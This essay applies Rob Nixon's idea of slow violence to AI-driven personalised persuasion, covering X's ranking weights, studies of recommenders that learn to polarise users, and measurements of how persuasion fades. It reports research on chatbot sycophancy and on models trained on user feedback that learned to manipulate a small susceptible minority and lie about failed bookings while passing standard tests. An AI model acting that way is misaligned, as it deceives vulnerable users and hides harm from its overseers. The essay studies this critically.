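# Slow violence and the cumulative harms of AI-driven personalised persuasion

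## What slow violence means and how the term reached AI

Slow violence is harm that builds up gradually, appears long after its cause and spreads over many places and people, so few people recognise it as violence. Rob Nixon, a scholar of literature and the environment, introduced the term in *Slow Violence and the Environmentalism of the Poor* (2011), a book about pollution, the aftermath of wars and climate change, and about the writers who campaigned against them. Other authors have since applied the term in other fields, and in the 2020s some began to apply it to artificial intelligence.

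Part of that interest concerns persuasion. Social media feeds choose posts for each user, and chatbots adapt their replies to the person typing. A single post or reply rarely changes much, but critics suspect that thousands of these small influences, each fitted to the individual, alter what people believe, feel and want over months or years, and that hardly anyone notices. This suspicion broadly resembles Nixon's concept. Whether it fits in detail depends on facts about the systems and on what Nixon meant, which is more specific than the phrase "slow violence" suggests.

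### Nixon's definition and two of his cases

Nixon defines slow violence as "a violence that occurs gradually and out of sight". Its destruction is delayed and spread across time and space, and people typically do not view it as violence at all. He contrasts it with the usual idea of violence as a sudden, visible event that happens to particular bodies at a particular moment. Climate change, deforestation, ocean acidification and toxic drift involve no such event. News media therefore overlook them, and politicians who face election every two or four years postpone action because any reward for it will go to someone else decades later.

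The book opens with a memo that Lawrence Summers, then chief economist of the World Bank (Nixon calls him its president), wrote on 12 December 1991. Summers called the economic logic of dumping toxic waste in the lowest-wage country "impeccable" and described countries in Africa as "vastly under polluted". Nixon takes the proposal at face value and finds two gains for rich countries, which would save money and quiet their own environmentalists, who objected to dumps and effluent close to home. The calculation leaves out the people who would receive the waste as political agents, future casualties and communities with their own environmental concerns. Nixon writes that if Summers had proposed invading Africa with weapons of mass destruction, everyone would have understood the plan as violence. A plan to poison people over decades is not seen that way, even though some of them may die from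 it.

Unlike the harm proposed in the memo, the harm from Agent Orange, the dioxin-contaminated herbicide that US forces sprayed in Vietnam, has already happened, but it is hard to count. Nixon quotes a 2003 *New York Times* editorial that put the toll at 1.5 million or more people killed "during our dozen years there". He objects that this phrase leaves out the hundreds of thousands of people who survived the war years and died later from the chemical. In a 2002 study, the environmental scientist Arnold Schecter found dioxin in the blood of Bien Hoa residents at 135 times the level in Hanoi, which is far north of the sprayed area. Dioxin builds up in the fat of ducks and fish that people eat, and the sick include thousands of children born decades after the war. As late as 2009, a committee of the US Institute of Medicine, which had by then linked seventeen conditions to Agent Orange, reported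 new evidence of a raised risk of Parkinson's disease and ischemic heart disease.

Agent Orange is a strong example of slow violence because it leaves a residue. A laboratory can find dioxin in people's blood thirty years later and compare a sprayed district with Hanoi, which was not sprayed. The delay keeps the harm out of the newspapers, but scientists can still find it. Anyone applying the concept to persuasion needs a similar way to detect past exposure and an unexposed group for comparison.

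### Galtung's structural violence and the place of time

The Norwegian sociologist and mathematician Johan Galtung broadened the meaning of "violence" before Nixon did. In 1969 he proposed the term "structural violence" for harm that social arrangements do to people without any single person inflicting it. He contrasted this with personal violence, which a person does inflict. Nixon's examples of structural violence range from unequal rates of illness under a commercialised health system to racism. He shares Galtung's concern with social justice and with harms whose agents stay hidden.

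Nixon objects that Galtung's idea is too static. Galtung described structural violence as "essentially static" and likened it to tranquil waters. Nixon sees in this the influence of 1960s structuralist theory, which tended to explain what people do by fixed systems. He intends slow violence to account for change over time, and writes of violence "decoupled from its original causes by the workings of time". In his cases, by the time people fall ill, the spraying has stopped, the officials have retired and memories have faded, so somebody has to reconstruct the connection between the act and the injury.

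That decoupling benefits whoever did the harm. In an interview with Social Text (2011), Nixon spoke of "temporal outsourcing", comparing it to the outsourcing of jobs and pollution to poorer countries. Those who fire depleted-uranium weapons or dump toxic electronic waste leave the harm to people in a later decade, often in a distant country. Because the harm does not look like "real" violence, they can deny responsibility and "build forgetfulness into their economic strategy", confident that they will not be held to account.

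Slow violence often has a perpetrator, while structural violence need not have one. Somebody decided to spray or dump a chemical, and could have decided otherwise. But the two ideas overlap, and Nixon allows that slow violence may include structural forms. In Chapter 16's *Slow Violence, Then and Now*, an interview from about a decade after the book, he gave COVID-19 as an example of structural inequities becoming slow violence. Vulnerabilities left behind by racist zoning laws, for instance, turned into unequal risks from the disease. The distinction matters for software because a feed that harms people the way a dumped chemical does has an owner who can be held responsible, but there may be nobody to hold responsible if it harms them the way a social structure does.

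### Six conditions

Six conditions for slow violence can be drawn from Nixon's introduction, although he doesn't list them himself. Each can be put as a question about feeds and chatbots.

1. The harm accumulates gradually. Nixon calls slow violence "incremental and accretive" and adds that it can also compound, as when worsening conditions of life feed a conflict that worsens them further. A persuasion system meets this condition only if small influences add up, instead of fading or cancelling each other out.

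2. It comes late. In the environmental cases the delay runs to years, decades or centuries. Software companies work on much shorter cycles, so the length of any lag between exposure and harm is something to find out.

3. Causes and victims are scattered. Pollutants mix and cross borders, and no single illness points back to a single act. A social media user likewise sees material from many authors, on several services, alongside family, school and television.

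4. It happens out of sight. Nixon has in mind distant publics and the news media, and the geographer Thom Davies has since asked to whom the harm is really invisible.

5. It falls unequally. People without resources are the principal casualties, and in Nixon's account their poverty, which the better-off also fail to see, makes the harm to them easier to ignore. A harm that fell evenly on everyone with a phone would miss this part of the concept.

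6. People do not recognise it as violence. Nixon wants them to, although critics dispute whether the word suits harm of this kind.

A researcher could in principle measure how a harm accumulates, how long it is delayed and how widely it is scattered. Whether people see and recognise the harm depends on who is looking, and can change even when the harm does not. The unequal burden is also measurable, but much of the moral argument in Nixon's book depends on it. It explains why societies tolerate the harm, since the people who bear it have little access to the media or to power. If the term is applied without this condition, it still describes how the harm happens but loses much of its moral criticism.

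### What Nixon says about screens

Nixon's introduction does mention digital technology, but as a source of distraction. He describes an age that keeps people "flicking and clicking distractedly" after quicker sensation. He borrows the writer Cory Doctorow's description of the electronic screen as an "ecosystem of interruption technologies" and the phrase "continuous partial attention" from Linda Stone, a former Microsoft executive. In each case, he worries that distracted people cannot attend to ecological damage that unfolds over generations. He treats short attention spans as an obstacle to seeing slow violence, not as an instance of it.

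Nixon comes nearer in one passage, where he writes that the spread of the internet has brought "rapid modifications to the human cortex" and compares the accelerating change in our brains with that in the planet's climate. The introduction cites no study for the claim about brains, and Nixon again draws a conclusion about attention, arguing that in a culture of shorter and faster stories it becomes harder to interest people in an aftermath that lasts for generations. He also sees a potential benefit in these interruption technologies, and told Social Text that they could connect activists at great speed in the right circumstances.

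Calling personalised persuasion slow violence therefore extends the concept. The book gives some support for this, since Nixon says that the scattering of harm over time also affects how people respond to domestic abuse and post-traumatic stress, neither of which involves a toxin. But in those cases the injury is well established, and he wants to change how people see it. With feeds and chatbots, the size of the effect, and in some cases its existence, is still in dispute, and calling it slow violence cannot settle the dispute.

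### Feeds, chatbots and personalised persuasion

A recommender system is software that selects which posts, videos or products from a large pool to show a particular user. *Bridging Systems* (2023), a paper on reducing destructive division through ranking and other means, gives the Twitter timeline, the Facebook feed and the YouTube homepage as prominent examples. Such software typically uses records of what this user and similar users did before to estimate how likely the user is to respond to each item, and then orders the items accordingly.

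"Respond" here means anything the platform can measure, such as a click, a like, a comment, a reshare, minutes of watching or a return the next day. Together these are called engagement, and engagement optimisation means training or tuning a system to increase it. Platforms use engagement because they cannot directly observe whether a post did anybody good, and because, as *Bridging Systems* notes, what people click on is often an effective guide to what they want. But outrage and sensation also draw clicks. *Re-ranking Using Large Language Models for Mitigating Exposure to Harmful Content* (2025) describes how a system that favours whatever attracts most interaction can therefore push users towards harmful material without anyone intending it.

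Chatbots use a different technology, the large language model, which is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. Developers first train the model on a huge amount of text, which makes it fluent, and then train it further to answer questions and follow instructions. This further training can use feedback from users, who press a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button or pick the better of two replies. The developer then adjusts the model to make replies like the approved ones more likely. Training on user feedback shares a weakness with optimising for engagement, because a thumbs-up records only that a reply pleased someone when they read it. They may not find out whether the advice was sound until weeks later, and the system has no button for recording that.

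A chatbot also adapts without retraining. Each reply depends on what the user has typed in the conversation, and some products keep notes on the user from one conversation to the next.

Personalised persuasion is influence on a person's beliefs, feelings or habits that a system adapts to data about that person, whether or not anyone intends a particular change. A campaign does this deliberately when it aims one advertisement at worried parents and another at worried pensioners. A video feed can do it without promoting any message, if a viewer lingers on alarming clips and the ranking system supplies more of them.

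Machine-learning researchers have their own name for harms of this kind, "systemic, delayed harms". *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (2023) uses the term for harms that affect groups of people and do not appear immediately. It argues that they can be more insidious than immediate harms because even systems that make only low-stakes decisions can cause them. Choosing whether to show one more post in a feed is an example of such a decision.

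The same paper singles out recommenders built with reinforcement learning, a method in which software earns a numerical reward for the results of its actions. Suppose the reward is a user's activity over several months. The software can raise it by finding better posts for the user as he is, or by changing his preferences, beliefs or moods so that he becomes more active. The reward does not distinguish between these. This provides a specific mechanism for cumulative persuasion, which Nixon's comments on attention lack. It is weaker as evidence of harm, because it concerns what training rewards, and the paper treats social media's contribution to mental health problems as speculation.

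### How the term came to AI

Writers have applied Nixon's phrase to technology in several ways, some of them far from persuasion. *Environmental Slow AI* (2026) applies it to the resource use and waste of generative AI, which affect places and generations other than those of the person typing the prompt. This is close to Nixon's own material. The paper also holds that his argument is fundamentally about perception rather than speed. That is partly right, since Nixon often returns to the problem of making harm visible, but his disagreement with Galtung is about time, and the passage of time is largely what hides the harm.

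*The Slow Violence of Emerging Technologies [part one]*, a newsletter essay, applies the idea more broadly. It argues that the benefits of new technologies concentrate among people who already have power, while the harms spread over many individual "experiences and indignities" until the person who caused them can no longer be seen. The point about visibility is a good one, but the essay moves too quickly from "Where there is harm, there is a perpetrator" to the conclusion that there is violence. Accidents also harm people, as do systems in which everybody behaved reasonably. An inquiry has to establish whether a given harm has a perpetrator.

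*Addressing Cumulative Online Harms Through Human Rights Law*, published in Tech Policy Press, argues that online harms are seldom single incidents, and that posts that do limited damage in small quantities can have serious effects once a platform's design amplifies and accumulates them. These effects range from subtle slights against protected groups to offline violence.

### Teo's slow violence to human rights

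The most developed application of the term to AI is Teo (2025), *Artificial intelligence and its 'slow violence' to human rights*, published online in August 2024 and in print in the journal *AI and Ethics* the following year. Sue Anne Teo is a human rights scholar who was a postdoctoral fellow at the Raoul Wallenberg Institute in Lund. Teo is dissatisfied that most writing on AI and human rights asks which right a system infringes, such as privacy or non-discrimination. Teo thinks the damage reaches the assumptions beneath those rights, and borrows Nixon's term for harms that are "grinding, gradual, attritional".

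Nixon describes slow violence against people and ecosystems, whereas Teo's article describes AI's slow violence "towards the human rights framework", which makes people suffer as the framework protects them less well. Teo follows the damage through three levels, beginning with the individual. Human rights law was meant to let people hold far more powerful bodies to account, but they can do this only if they can tell that something has gone wrong and who is responsible. People harmed by AI systems are less and less able to understand the harm or to seek accountability for it.

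Teo's earlier paper, *How Artificial Intelligence Systems Challenge the Conceptual Foundations* (2022), identifies three mismatches between the harms that AI causes and the harms that human rights law is designed to address: how noticeable they are, when they occur and what causes them. These closely resemble the invisibility, delay and scattered causes that Nixon describes. Teo cites the disability rights activist Mia Ahlgren, who asks how a disabled applicant rejected in the first round of hiring could know that an algorithm made the decision and that disability played a part. Without knowing this, the applicant would see no grounds for complaint.

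Teo then moves from the individual to particular rights, including privacy, freedom of expression and freedom of thought. Lawmakers shaped each right for certain reasons and on certain assumptions, and Teo argues that AI undoes these while the wording of the right stays the same. The last level is human dignity, the value on which the whole framework rests, and Teo argues that even generous readings of it cannot meet some of the new challenges. Teo (2023) had sought a remedy in reinterpreting dignity as human vulnerability, and the later article sketches perspectives for a new model of accountability. Nixon's concern with the poor has no obvious counterpart in this scheme, which describes what can happen to anyone who faces an AI system.

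Personalised persuasion bears most directly on freedom of thought. Teo (2024), in *How to think about freedom of thought (and opinion)*, divides this right into three elements: the right to keep one's thoughts private, the right not to have them manipulated, and the right not to be punished for them. The right is absolute under human rights law. Online platforms put it under strain because they can tailor the choices each person sees to what they know or infer about that person, and can do so for a great many people at once.

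Teo proposes judging manipulation objectively. A court or regulator would assess the practice itself, without having to show that it changed anybody's mind. This would help with slow harms, because claimants would not need to wait years for an effect and then trace it back to a feed. However, a finding of manipulation would not establish damage, since a platform might breach the right without changing anyone's opinions. Although the proposal could justify regulation, it could not show that persuasion accumulates, which the comparison with Agent Orange requires.

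Teo (2025) discusses recommender systems more concretely in *The Unbearable Likeness of Being*, a companion paper on the social side of human rights. Teo points out that people who claim a harm normally compare their treatment with someone else's. A personalised feed removes that comparison. A user whose post disappears cannot easily learn whether the platform took down the same post on another account, or whether context made the difference, because each user's experience sits in what Teo calls a personalised silo. Users therefore cannot make the kind of comparison that was possible between Bien Hoa and Hanoi in the Vietnam case, although the company that runs the feed can compare groups of accounts whenever it chooses.

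Teo is cautious about effects and acknowledges that studies of echo chambers and filter bubbles point in opposite directions. For Teo, the wrong lies in the loss of a common setting in which people can judge what is true. On this account, amplified misinformation during the COVID-19 pandemic was a danger whether or not it lowered vaccination rates. This will not satisfy a reader who wants to know how much harm was done, and it moves the argument some way from Nixon's, which concerns deaths and illnesses that can be counted.

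Teo also points out that users help shape what the system does to them, and may become "co-authors of their own resulting harm". Toxic waste does not present this difficulty, since nobody in Bien Hoa had a hand in the spraying. Someone who scrolls past one video and watches the next gives the software data it uses to choose the one after that, so the user's clicks are among the causes of the harm, along with the ranking that prompted them. Teo does not think consent resolves the problem, because many companies rely on psychological techniques that work below the level of deliberate choice.

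## How engagement optimisation shapes what people see and hear

Teo points out that users' clicks help cause what they see next. Software ranks posts by the reactions it predicts, users react, and the company trains the next version of the software on those reactions. X, formerly Twitter, is a good place to study this loop because it has published much of its code and, in 2023 and again in 2026, the weights it uses to score posts.

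### From candidate posts to a ranked feed

*Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (Li and Gao, 2026) describes how X's For You timeline worked in 2023. Each time a user asked for a feed, the software collected roughly 1,500 candidate posts, about half of them from accounts the user followed. A simple model narrowed the pool. A neural network then used several thousand pieces of information about the user, the author, the post and past engagement to estimate how likely the user was to like each remaining post, reply to it, retweet it, watch its video or react negatively to it. The software combined these estimates into one score per post and sorted the posts by score.

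Other rules then change the order of posts. In 2023 Twitter multiplied the scores of paying subscribers' posts by between two and four. JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blog post based on an AI-assisted reading of X's August 2026 code, lists several newer rules. A second post from the same account keeps only 62.5% of its score, and a post from an account the user doesn't follow keeps 75%. Of a few thousand candidate posts, 35 reach the screen.

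The company records which posts a user likes, argues with or scrolls past. *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (2021) describes how Twitter trained its ranking models on engagement data from most of its users, leaving out a control group who saw an unranked timeline. A control group lets a company measure the long-run effects of ranking, much as Hanoi served as a comparison for scientists measuring the effects of spraying in Bien Hoa. For everybody else, the training data consist largely of reactions to posts that an earlier model picked. If a user saw many political arguments last month, the company has much more data on how they respond to arguments than on their interest in other subjects, such as gardening.

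### The score and a worked example

Twitter's score has a simple form:

score(u, i) = sum over actions a of w_a × P(a | u, i)

Here u is the user, i is the post, and a is an action such as a like or a reply. P(a | u, i) is the model's estimated probability that the user will take that action on seeing the post, and w_a is the weight the company gives to the action. As Li and Gao point out, the probabilities are forecasts, whereas the weights reflect the company's judgement of how much each action is worth.

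The ranking weights Twitter published in 2023 were 0.5 for a like, 1.0 for a retweet and 13.5 for a reply. If the model gives post A a 10% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a reply, A scores 0.5 × 0.10 + 13.5 × 0.01 = 0.185. If it gives post B a 4% chance of a like and a 3% chance of a reply, B scores 0.5 × 0.04 + 13.5 × 0.03 = 0.425. B ranks higher, although the user is less than half as likely to like it. With the like weight at 0.5, B would rank higher at any reply weight above 1.5. A reply has the same weight whether it thanks the person who posted or insults them.

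JOPR explains that these weights multiply one viewer's predicted probabilities and do not count reactions that have already happened. People often misread them as an exchange rate between likes and replies. After the August 2026 release, many repeated the mistaken claim that one report of a post cancels 468 likes, which comes from dividing the report weight of 234 by the like weight of 0.5. The report weight is large because reports are so rare that a small weight would leave them with no influence on the score.

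Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, wrote in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?* that no major platform had published its engagement formula before. Twitter adjusted the formula's weights too often to keep them in the released code, so it had to publish them in a separate file, which it changed once soon after the release. Somebody at the company therefore chose the weight of 13.5 and could have chosen another number. Lawsuits over platform design try to identify decisions of this kind.

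### What X has released since 2023

X's next large release, in 2025, revealed less about the objective. Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *A Code-Level Audit of X*, traced the timeline backwards through about 615,000 lines of code to find out what determined each post's place. The ranking model predicted 15 kinds of engagement. The code listed 30 weights, but each had a default of zero, and X did not publish the values it used. Outsiders could therefore see which reactions the system predicted but not which ones it rewarded. The audit found 13 gaps like this, where running code relied on a model, list or setting that X had left out. Several involved Grok, X's large language model, which can label posts as spam or low quality using criteria that X has not released.

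In January 2026 Elon Musk promised to publish X's algorithm and to repeat the release every four weeks, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026). That month's code had a new prediction model, which X's documentation describes as based on Grok, but it kept the weighted sum. X published the weights on 13 August, in a release that TechCrunch reported and Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms* quoted. A like still counted for 0.5, but the weight of a reply had fallen from 13.5 to 5.0. With these weights, the invented post A scores 0.100 and post B scores 0.170, so B still ranks higher.

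Li and Gao found much the same on a larger scale. They rebuilt the 2023 algorithm, ran it on posts about the 2024 US election and then applied the new weights, which left the order of posts almost unchanged (a correlation of 0.995 with the old order). Of the 2,083 other sets of weights they tried, about three quarters increased the advantage of posts linking to low-credibility sources. They got better results in the simulation with a rule that cut a post's score unless the model predicted enough replies and quotes. At a demanding setting, this reduced low-credibility sources' share of exposure by about 8%. All these results come from simulated users, although Li and Gao fitted the simulation to real records.

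One smaller change may have mattered more than the new reply weight. *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (404 Media, 2026) printed an August 2026 response to criticism of the feed from Nikita Bier, X's former head of product. Bier said X had known that people who replied angrily were then shown more posts that made them angry. He said that the month before, X had given predicted replies to friends' posts "a 15x boost", and that posts that made people angry had fallen by an order of magnitude. The published code gives a smaller boost. According to JOPR, it adds 15 to the reply weight of 5 when two users follow each other and the post is an original one, which makes the weight four times as large. That is still enough to reverse the example, because post A scores 0.250 if it comes from a friend and beats a stranger's post B.

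Bier gave no data for the fall, and Bekavac and Mayer note that outsiders cannot confirm that published code is the code a company runs. By Bier's account, though, X traced the problem to one part of its own software and changed it. Bier did not say how long the company had known about the problem. The episode differs from the use of dioxin in Vietnam, where the poison stayed in the food chain after the spraying stopped. But changing the software does not settle whether the earlier feed had lasting effects on the people who saw it.

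### Why a system that plans ahead can gain by changing its user

The published score concerns one post at one moment. Suppose a company rewards its software for total engagement over two days. A familiar kind of post earns 0.5 today and 0.5 tomorrow, for a total of 1.0. Another kind earns only 0.4 today, but it changes the user so that tomorrow's engagement rises to 0.8, for a total of 1.2. The software would choose the second kind, although it would choose the first if only today counted. It would still choose the second if tomorrow counted for less than today, as long as it counted for more than a third as much. The numbers are invented, and the same rise could come from a user discovering chess or becoming too anxious about crime to stop checking.

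*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) showed that this incentive can appear even when designers reward software only for immediate results. In the simplest test, one action gave less immediate reward but improved the conditions for the next step. Learning algorithms trained on immediate reward usually did not take it. The researchers then added an outer process that compared several learners and copied the settings of the more successful ones, and learners began to take the action. In a simulated recommender, the same process increased the changes in users. As a remedy, the researchers moved learners between groups of users, so that a learner no longer benefited from the changes it had caused.

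Ordinary product testing resembles this outer process. A firm gives two versions of a feed to different groups for several weeks and keeps the version that brings more people back. If one version does better because it has changed its users' habits, the firm will keep it, even if nobody there planned the change. This is an inference from how such tests work, and the experiment by Krueger and colleagues did not involve any company's product.

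Evans and Kasirzadeh (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, built a simulated feed of political content and trained a recommender on it with a standard form of reinforcement learning. The recommender learned to polarise the simulated users with its early recommendations, because polarised users then responded more reliably to partisan posts. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, used records of past interactions to estimate, before deployment, how a new recommender would alter users' preferences. They then penalised the recommender for shifts outside a range they considered safe. In simulation, the penalised recommender avoided the unwanted shifts and still produced engagement.

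Deciding which preference shifts are unwanted is difficult because good teachers and good record shops also change what people like. Carroll and colleagues compared the recommender's effect with an estimate of how preferences would develop without its influence. This is a reasonable start, but people who grow up with feeds have no history of preferences formed without them to use for comparison.

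These three studies used simulated users whose preferences changed according to rules the researchers wrote. The results show that the incentive exists and that ordinary training methods can produce recommenders that exploit it. They do not show how much real users' preferences change, or that any company runs such a recommender. The weighted sum that X has published has no term for users' future preferences.

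More recent work describes how harm could build up without anyone planning it. *Addressing the "Cursed Equilibrium" of Social Media Algorithms* (Rand and Hendrix, 2025) includes one such account, from an interview with Cristiana Firullo, a doctoral student at Cornell. While she had an eating disorder, Firullo kept seeing videos about food and exercise on Instagram when she wanted entertainment. She argues that engagement data does not show whether someone is enjoying a video or obsessed with it, and that a person who cannot look away gives the stronger signal, so the software supplies more of the same and the obsession deepens. Firullo calls these posts "jointly harmful", although no moderator would remove a smoothie recipe.

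Firullo's account closely fits Nixon's phrase "incremental and accretive", because it describes posts that do harm only as they accumulate. It is a hypothesis drawn from one person's experience. In this account, the harm falls on people who already have a particular vulnerability, so an average over all users could easily miss it.

### Chatbots and the reward for agreement

A developer can train a chatbot to write replies that score well, much as a feed ranks posts by score. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 70% of users would approve a reply praising their business plan, and 55% would approve one pointing out that the plan will run out of money by March. Training on approval therefore favours praise, and because users rate the replies long before March, their ratings don't reflect what happens to the plan.

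In real ratings, people favour agreement to some extent. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) examined data in which people had chosen between pairs of replies, and found that a reply was more likely to be chosen if it matched the user's views. Sycophancy means agreeing with or flattering the user when this makes a reply less accurate or its advice worse. Both the human judges and the models trained to imitate them sometimes rated a well-written sycophantic reply above a correct one.

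A developer who selects chatbot versions by how many users return the next month will favour a version that solves people's problems well, but also one that people return to because they have stopped asking their friends. The return rate doesn't distinguish between the two. A developer can therefore meet a retention target with or without making users dependent, and finding out whether usefulness or dependence contributes more would require evidence about what users do away from the product.

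Memory lets AI systems treat each user differently. The Centre for Future Generations' *How the effects of AI systems compound in people and society* cites comparisons in which leading models endorsed users' judgements around 45% more often than humans did in similar situations. It also reports that a model becomes more likely to agree with a user when it has more information about them. The second finding matters more for personalised persuasion because testers, who can notice uniform flattery in any conversation, will miss flattery that depends on a user's history unless they have that history.

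In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained language models on feedback from simulated users in several settings, including therapy-style conversations, help with bookings, advice on a tempting but harmful habit and political questions. The models learned to win approval in harmful ways, such as telling a user that a failed booking had gone through.

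Even when the researchers made only 2% of the simulated users susceptible to manipulation, the models learned to recognise those users from the conversation and manipulate them, while behaving acceptably with nearly everybody else. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often missed the problem. Adding safety training and having another model veto bad replies during training helped in some cases, but in others the manipulation became subtler.

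If real users produced the same result, it would be close to what Nixon describes, a harm to a few people whom most others never see. The study has two large limits. Language models played the users, and the researchers decided what the susceptible ones would approve of. The training also relied on user approval far more heavily than a commercial developer is likely to, since developers usually combine several kinds of feedback. When OpenAI withdrew an overly flattering update to GPT-4o in April 2025, it partly blamed a new signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, but that update flattered users in general, so it is poor evidence of targeting.

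### Audits of what the feed promotes

Researchers outside the companies can compare a ranked feed with what its users say they want. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2025), Milli, Carroll and colleagues did this on Twitter in February 2023, shortly before the company published its code. A browser extension collected posts from the ranked timelines of 806 users and the posts each would have seen in chronological order. The users then answered questions about both sets, so the comparison did not rely on any measure of engagement.

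Among political posts, 62% of those the algorithm selected expressed anger, compared with 52% of those in the chronological timeline. Hostility towards the other political side appeared in 46% of the algorithm's political selections and 38% of the chronological ones. Users said the algorithm's political selections made them feel worse about the other side, and they did not prefer those posts to the chronological ones. Across all posts, political or not, they slightly preferred the algorithm's choices.

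The study also re-ranked the posts by what users said they wanted to see. That reduced anger and hostility, but it also showed people fewer posts from the other political side. A company that ranked posts this way instead of by clicks would make its feed calmer, but might also narrow the range of political views users see.

A later audit, *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (2026), measured X's feeds against users' general values. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues recruited 715 American users of X in September and October 2024, with quotas for ethnicity, gender and party. Participants completed a questionnaire on 19 basic values, such as tradition, caring for others and hedonism. They also installed an extension that recorded both their Following feed, which shows accounts they had chosen, and their algorithmic For You feed. An AI model labelled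 the values each post expressed.

Posts from followed accounts matched the participants' own values, but the values the algorithm amplified in the posts it added correlated negatively with the values participants held, and the gap was wider for Democrats. This is a demanding comparison because people choose whom to follow, so even randomly picked posts from strangers would suit them less well. The researchers therefore also looked at what participants did over the next 24 hours. *Social media algorithms on X promote content that conflicts with your values* (Petrova, 2026) reports that people liked and reposted posts that generally agreed with their values. The posts they replied to agreed less, and Democrats replied on average to posts that slightly conflicted with their values.

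Replies made up only 6.8% of interactions, but the last weights Twitter published before the audit favoured them heavily. The study proposes that arguing with a post brings more posts like it, in "runaway feedback loops of increasing value misalignment". Bier's remarks about angry replies support the claim that arguing brings more such posts. The data don't show that the loops are "runaway", because the study recorded only two feeds and one day of reactions and didn't follow anyone through repeated rounds.

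The two recent studies of X also interpret replies differently. Li and Gao treat a reply as a thoughtful response because it takes more effort than a like. They found that replies made up 46.4% of the engagement on posts linking to credible sources, but 33.0% on comparable posts linking to low-credibility sources. Epstein and colleagues think a reply is often part of an argument. Both interpretations can be right, because people may argue at length with a post from a respectable newspaper. In that case, giving replies a high weight would promote credible sources but also fill the feed with posts the user dislikes, and no single weight would both promote the former and keep out the latter.

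Studies of alternatives to engagement ranking are consistent with the audits. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025), participants ranked their feeds by values they had chosen, and the resulting order did not correlate with the engagement ranking. The young adults in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) clearly distinguished what tends to draw engagement from what an ideal feed should put first. They also judged a feed as a whole, by its balance and variety, whereas a formula that scores posts one at a time has to add those qualities afterwards.

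These audits describe what a feed showed people over a short period. Testing whether the selection changed them requires an experiment that assigns people to different feeds, as Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) did on X in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*. Audits also go out of date quickly because the systems change often. *Visibility Allocation Systems* (Ionescu, Forsberg and colleagues, 2025) warns that it can be unclear which version a study evaluated and whether its conclusions still apply. Both audits of X took place before the August 2026 weights and the bonus for friends' posts.

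### What engagement gets right

Platforms can fairly reply that engagement usually reflects something people value. The audits partly support this, since users slightly preferred Twitter's ranked posts overall and their likes and reposts matched their values. Twitter reported on the blog of TensorFlow (2019), the machine-learning library it used, that both its surveys and its metrics showed users were more satisfied when the timeline put the best tweets first. Even Firullo, who considers engagement a bad proxy, thinks platforms want happy users who will come back, and attributes the harm to crude software. What people say they want is also an imperfect guide, since someone may tell a researcher they would like more science and less gossip but still enjoy the gossip after work.

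Companies do not rely only on clicks. The Knight First Amendment Institute article supports the large weight that Twitter's 2023 formula gave to negative feedback, such as pressing "not interested", because it lets users signal what they do not want. X's 2026 code sharply lowers a post's score for a predicted report, limits how often one author appears and reserves a place in the feed for an occasional survey. These signals correct some of the errors that come from counting replies and likes. But Twitter's claim about satisfaction rests on the company's own surveys, and the existence of a survey does not show how much its answers influence the ranking.

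Surveys have another weakness if feeds change what people want. Someone whose interests have narrowed over two years answers according to their current interests, and may be satisfied with the feed. To detect the change, a researcher would need that person's answers from before it began, or a comparable group who used a different feed.

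## Whether repeated persuasion adds up

Small influences can add up only if each one outlasts the exposure that caused it. Dioxin accumulates because the body clears it slowly, and much of the dioxin from one contaminated meal is still there at the next. If the effect of a persuasive conversation faded within days, someone could have hundreds of these conversations and hold nearly the same opinion as after one. Whether persuasion is "incremental and accretive", in Nixon's phrase, therefore depends largely on how fast its effects fade, which several experiments have measured.

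### What remains after a month

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025) reports the largest of these experiments, which involved 76,977 adults in the UK, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it with a model instructed to persuade them, and rated it again. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. Without tailoring to the individual, they moved opinion by about 8.5 points compared with a control group.

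A month after people talked with GPT-4o, researchers surveyed them and found that 36% of the immediate persuasive effect remained from one set of conversations and 42% from another.

Suppose someone has one such conversation every month on the same issue. Each moves their opinion by d points, and a share r of whatever has built up survives to the next month. The total is d after the first conversation, d + rd after the second and d + rd + r²d after the third. If this continues, it approaches a limit:

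total = d / (1 − r)

With r between 0.36 and 0.42, the limit is 1.6 to 1.7 times the effect of one conversation. If d is 8.5 points, opinion levels off 13 to 15 points from where it started. Three conversations produce more than 90% of that shift, and three months without a conversation would undo more than 90% of it.

The same formula gives a very different result for a persistent poison. If a toxin has a half-life of seven years, a figure chosen only for illustration, the body keeps about 99.2% of it from one month to the next. A person who takes in one dose a month eventually carries about 122 doses, and takes seven years to reach half that amount.

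The formula assumes that the same share of the effect fades every month. But the survey would have given the same result if about 60% of the effect had vanished in the first few days and the rest had become permanent. Each conversation would then leave a permanent 0.36 to 0.42 of its effect. After twelve monthly conversations, the total would be 5.0 to 5.6 times the effect of one conversation, or more than 40 points on the 100-point scale, and it would keep growing until the person's opinion could move no further.

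A single follow-up at one month cannot show whether the effect keeps fading at a constant rate or leaves a permanent residue, because both accounts predict the same result at that point. At two months, constant fading would leave 13% to 18% of the original effect, while a permanent residue would leave 36% to 42%. Surveying the same people again at two months, with no further conversations in between, would show which account is closer.

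### Later measurements

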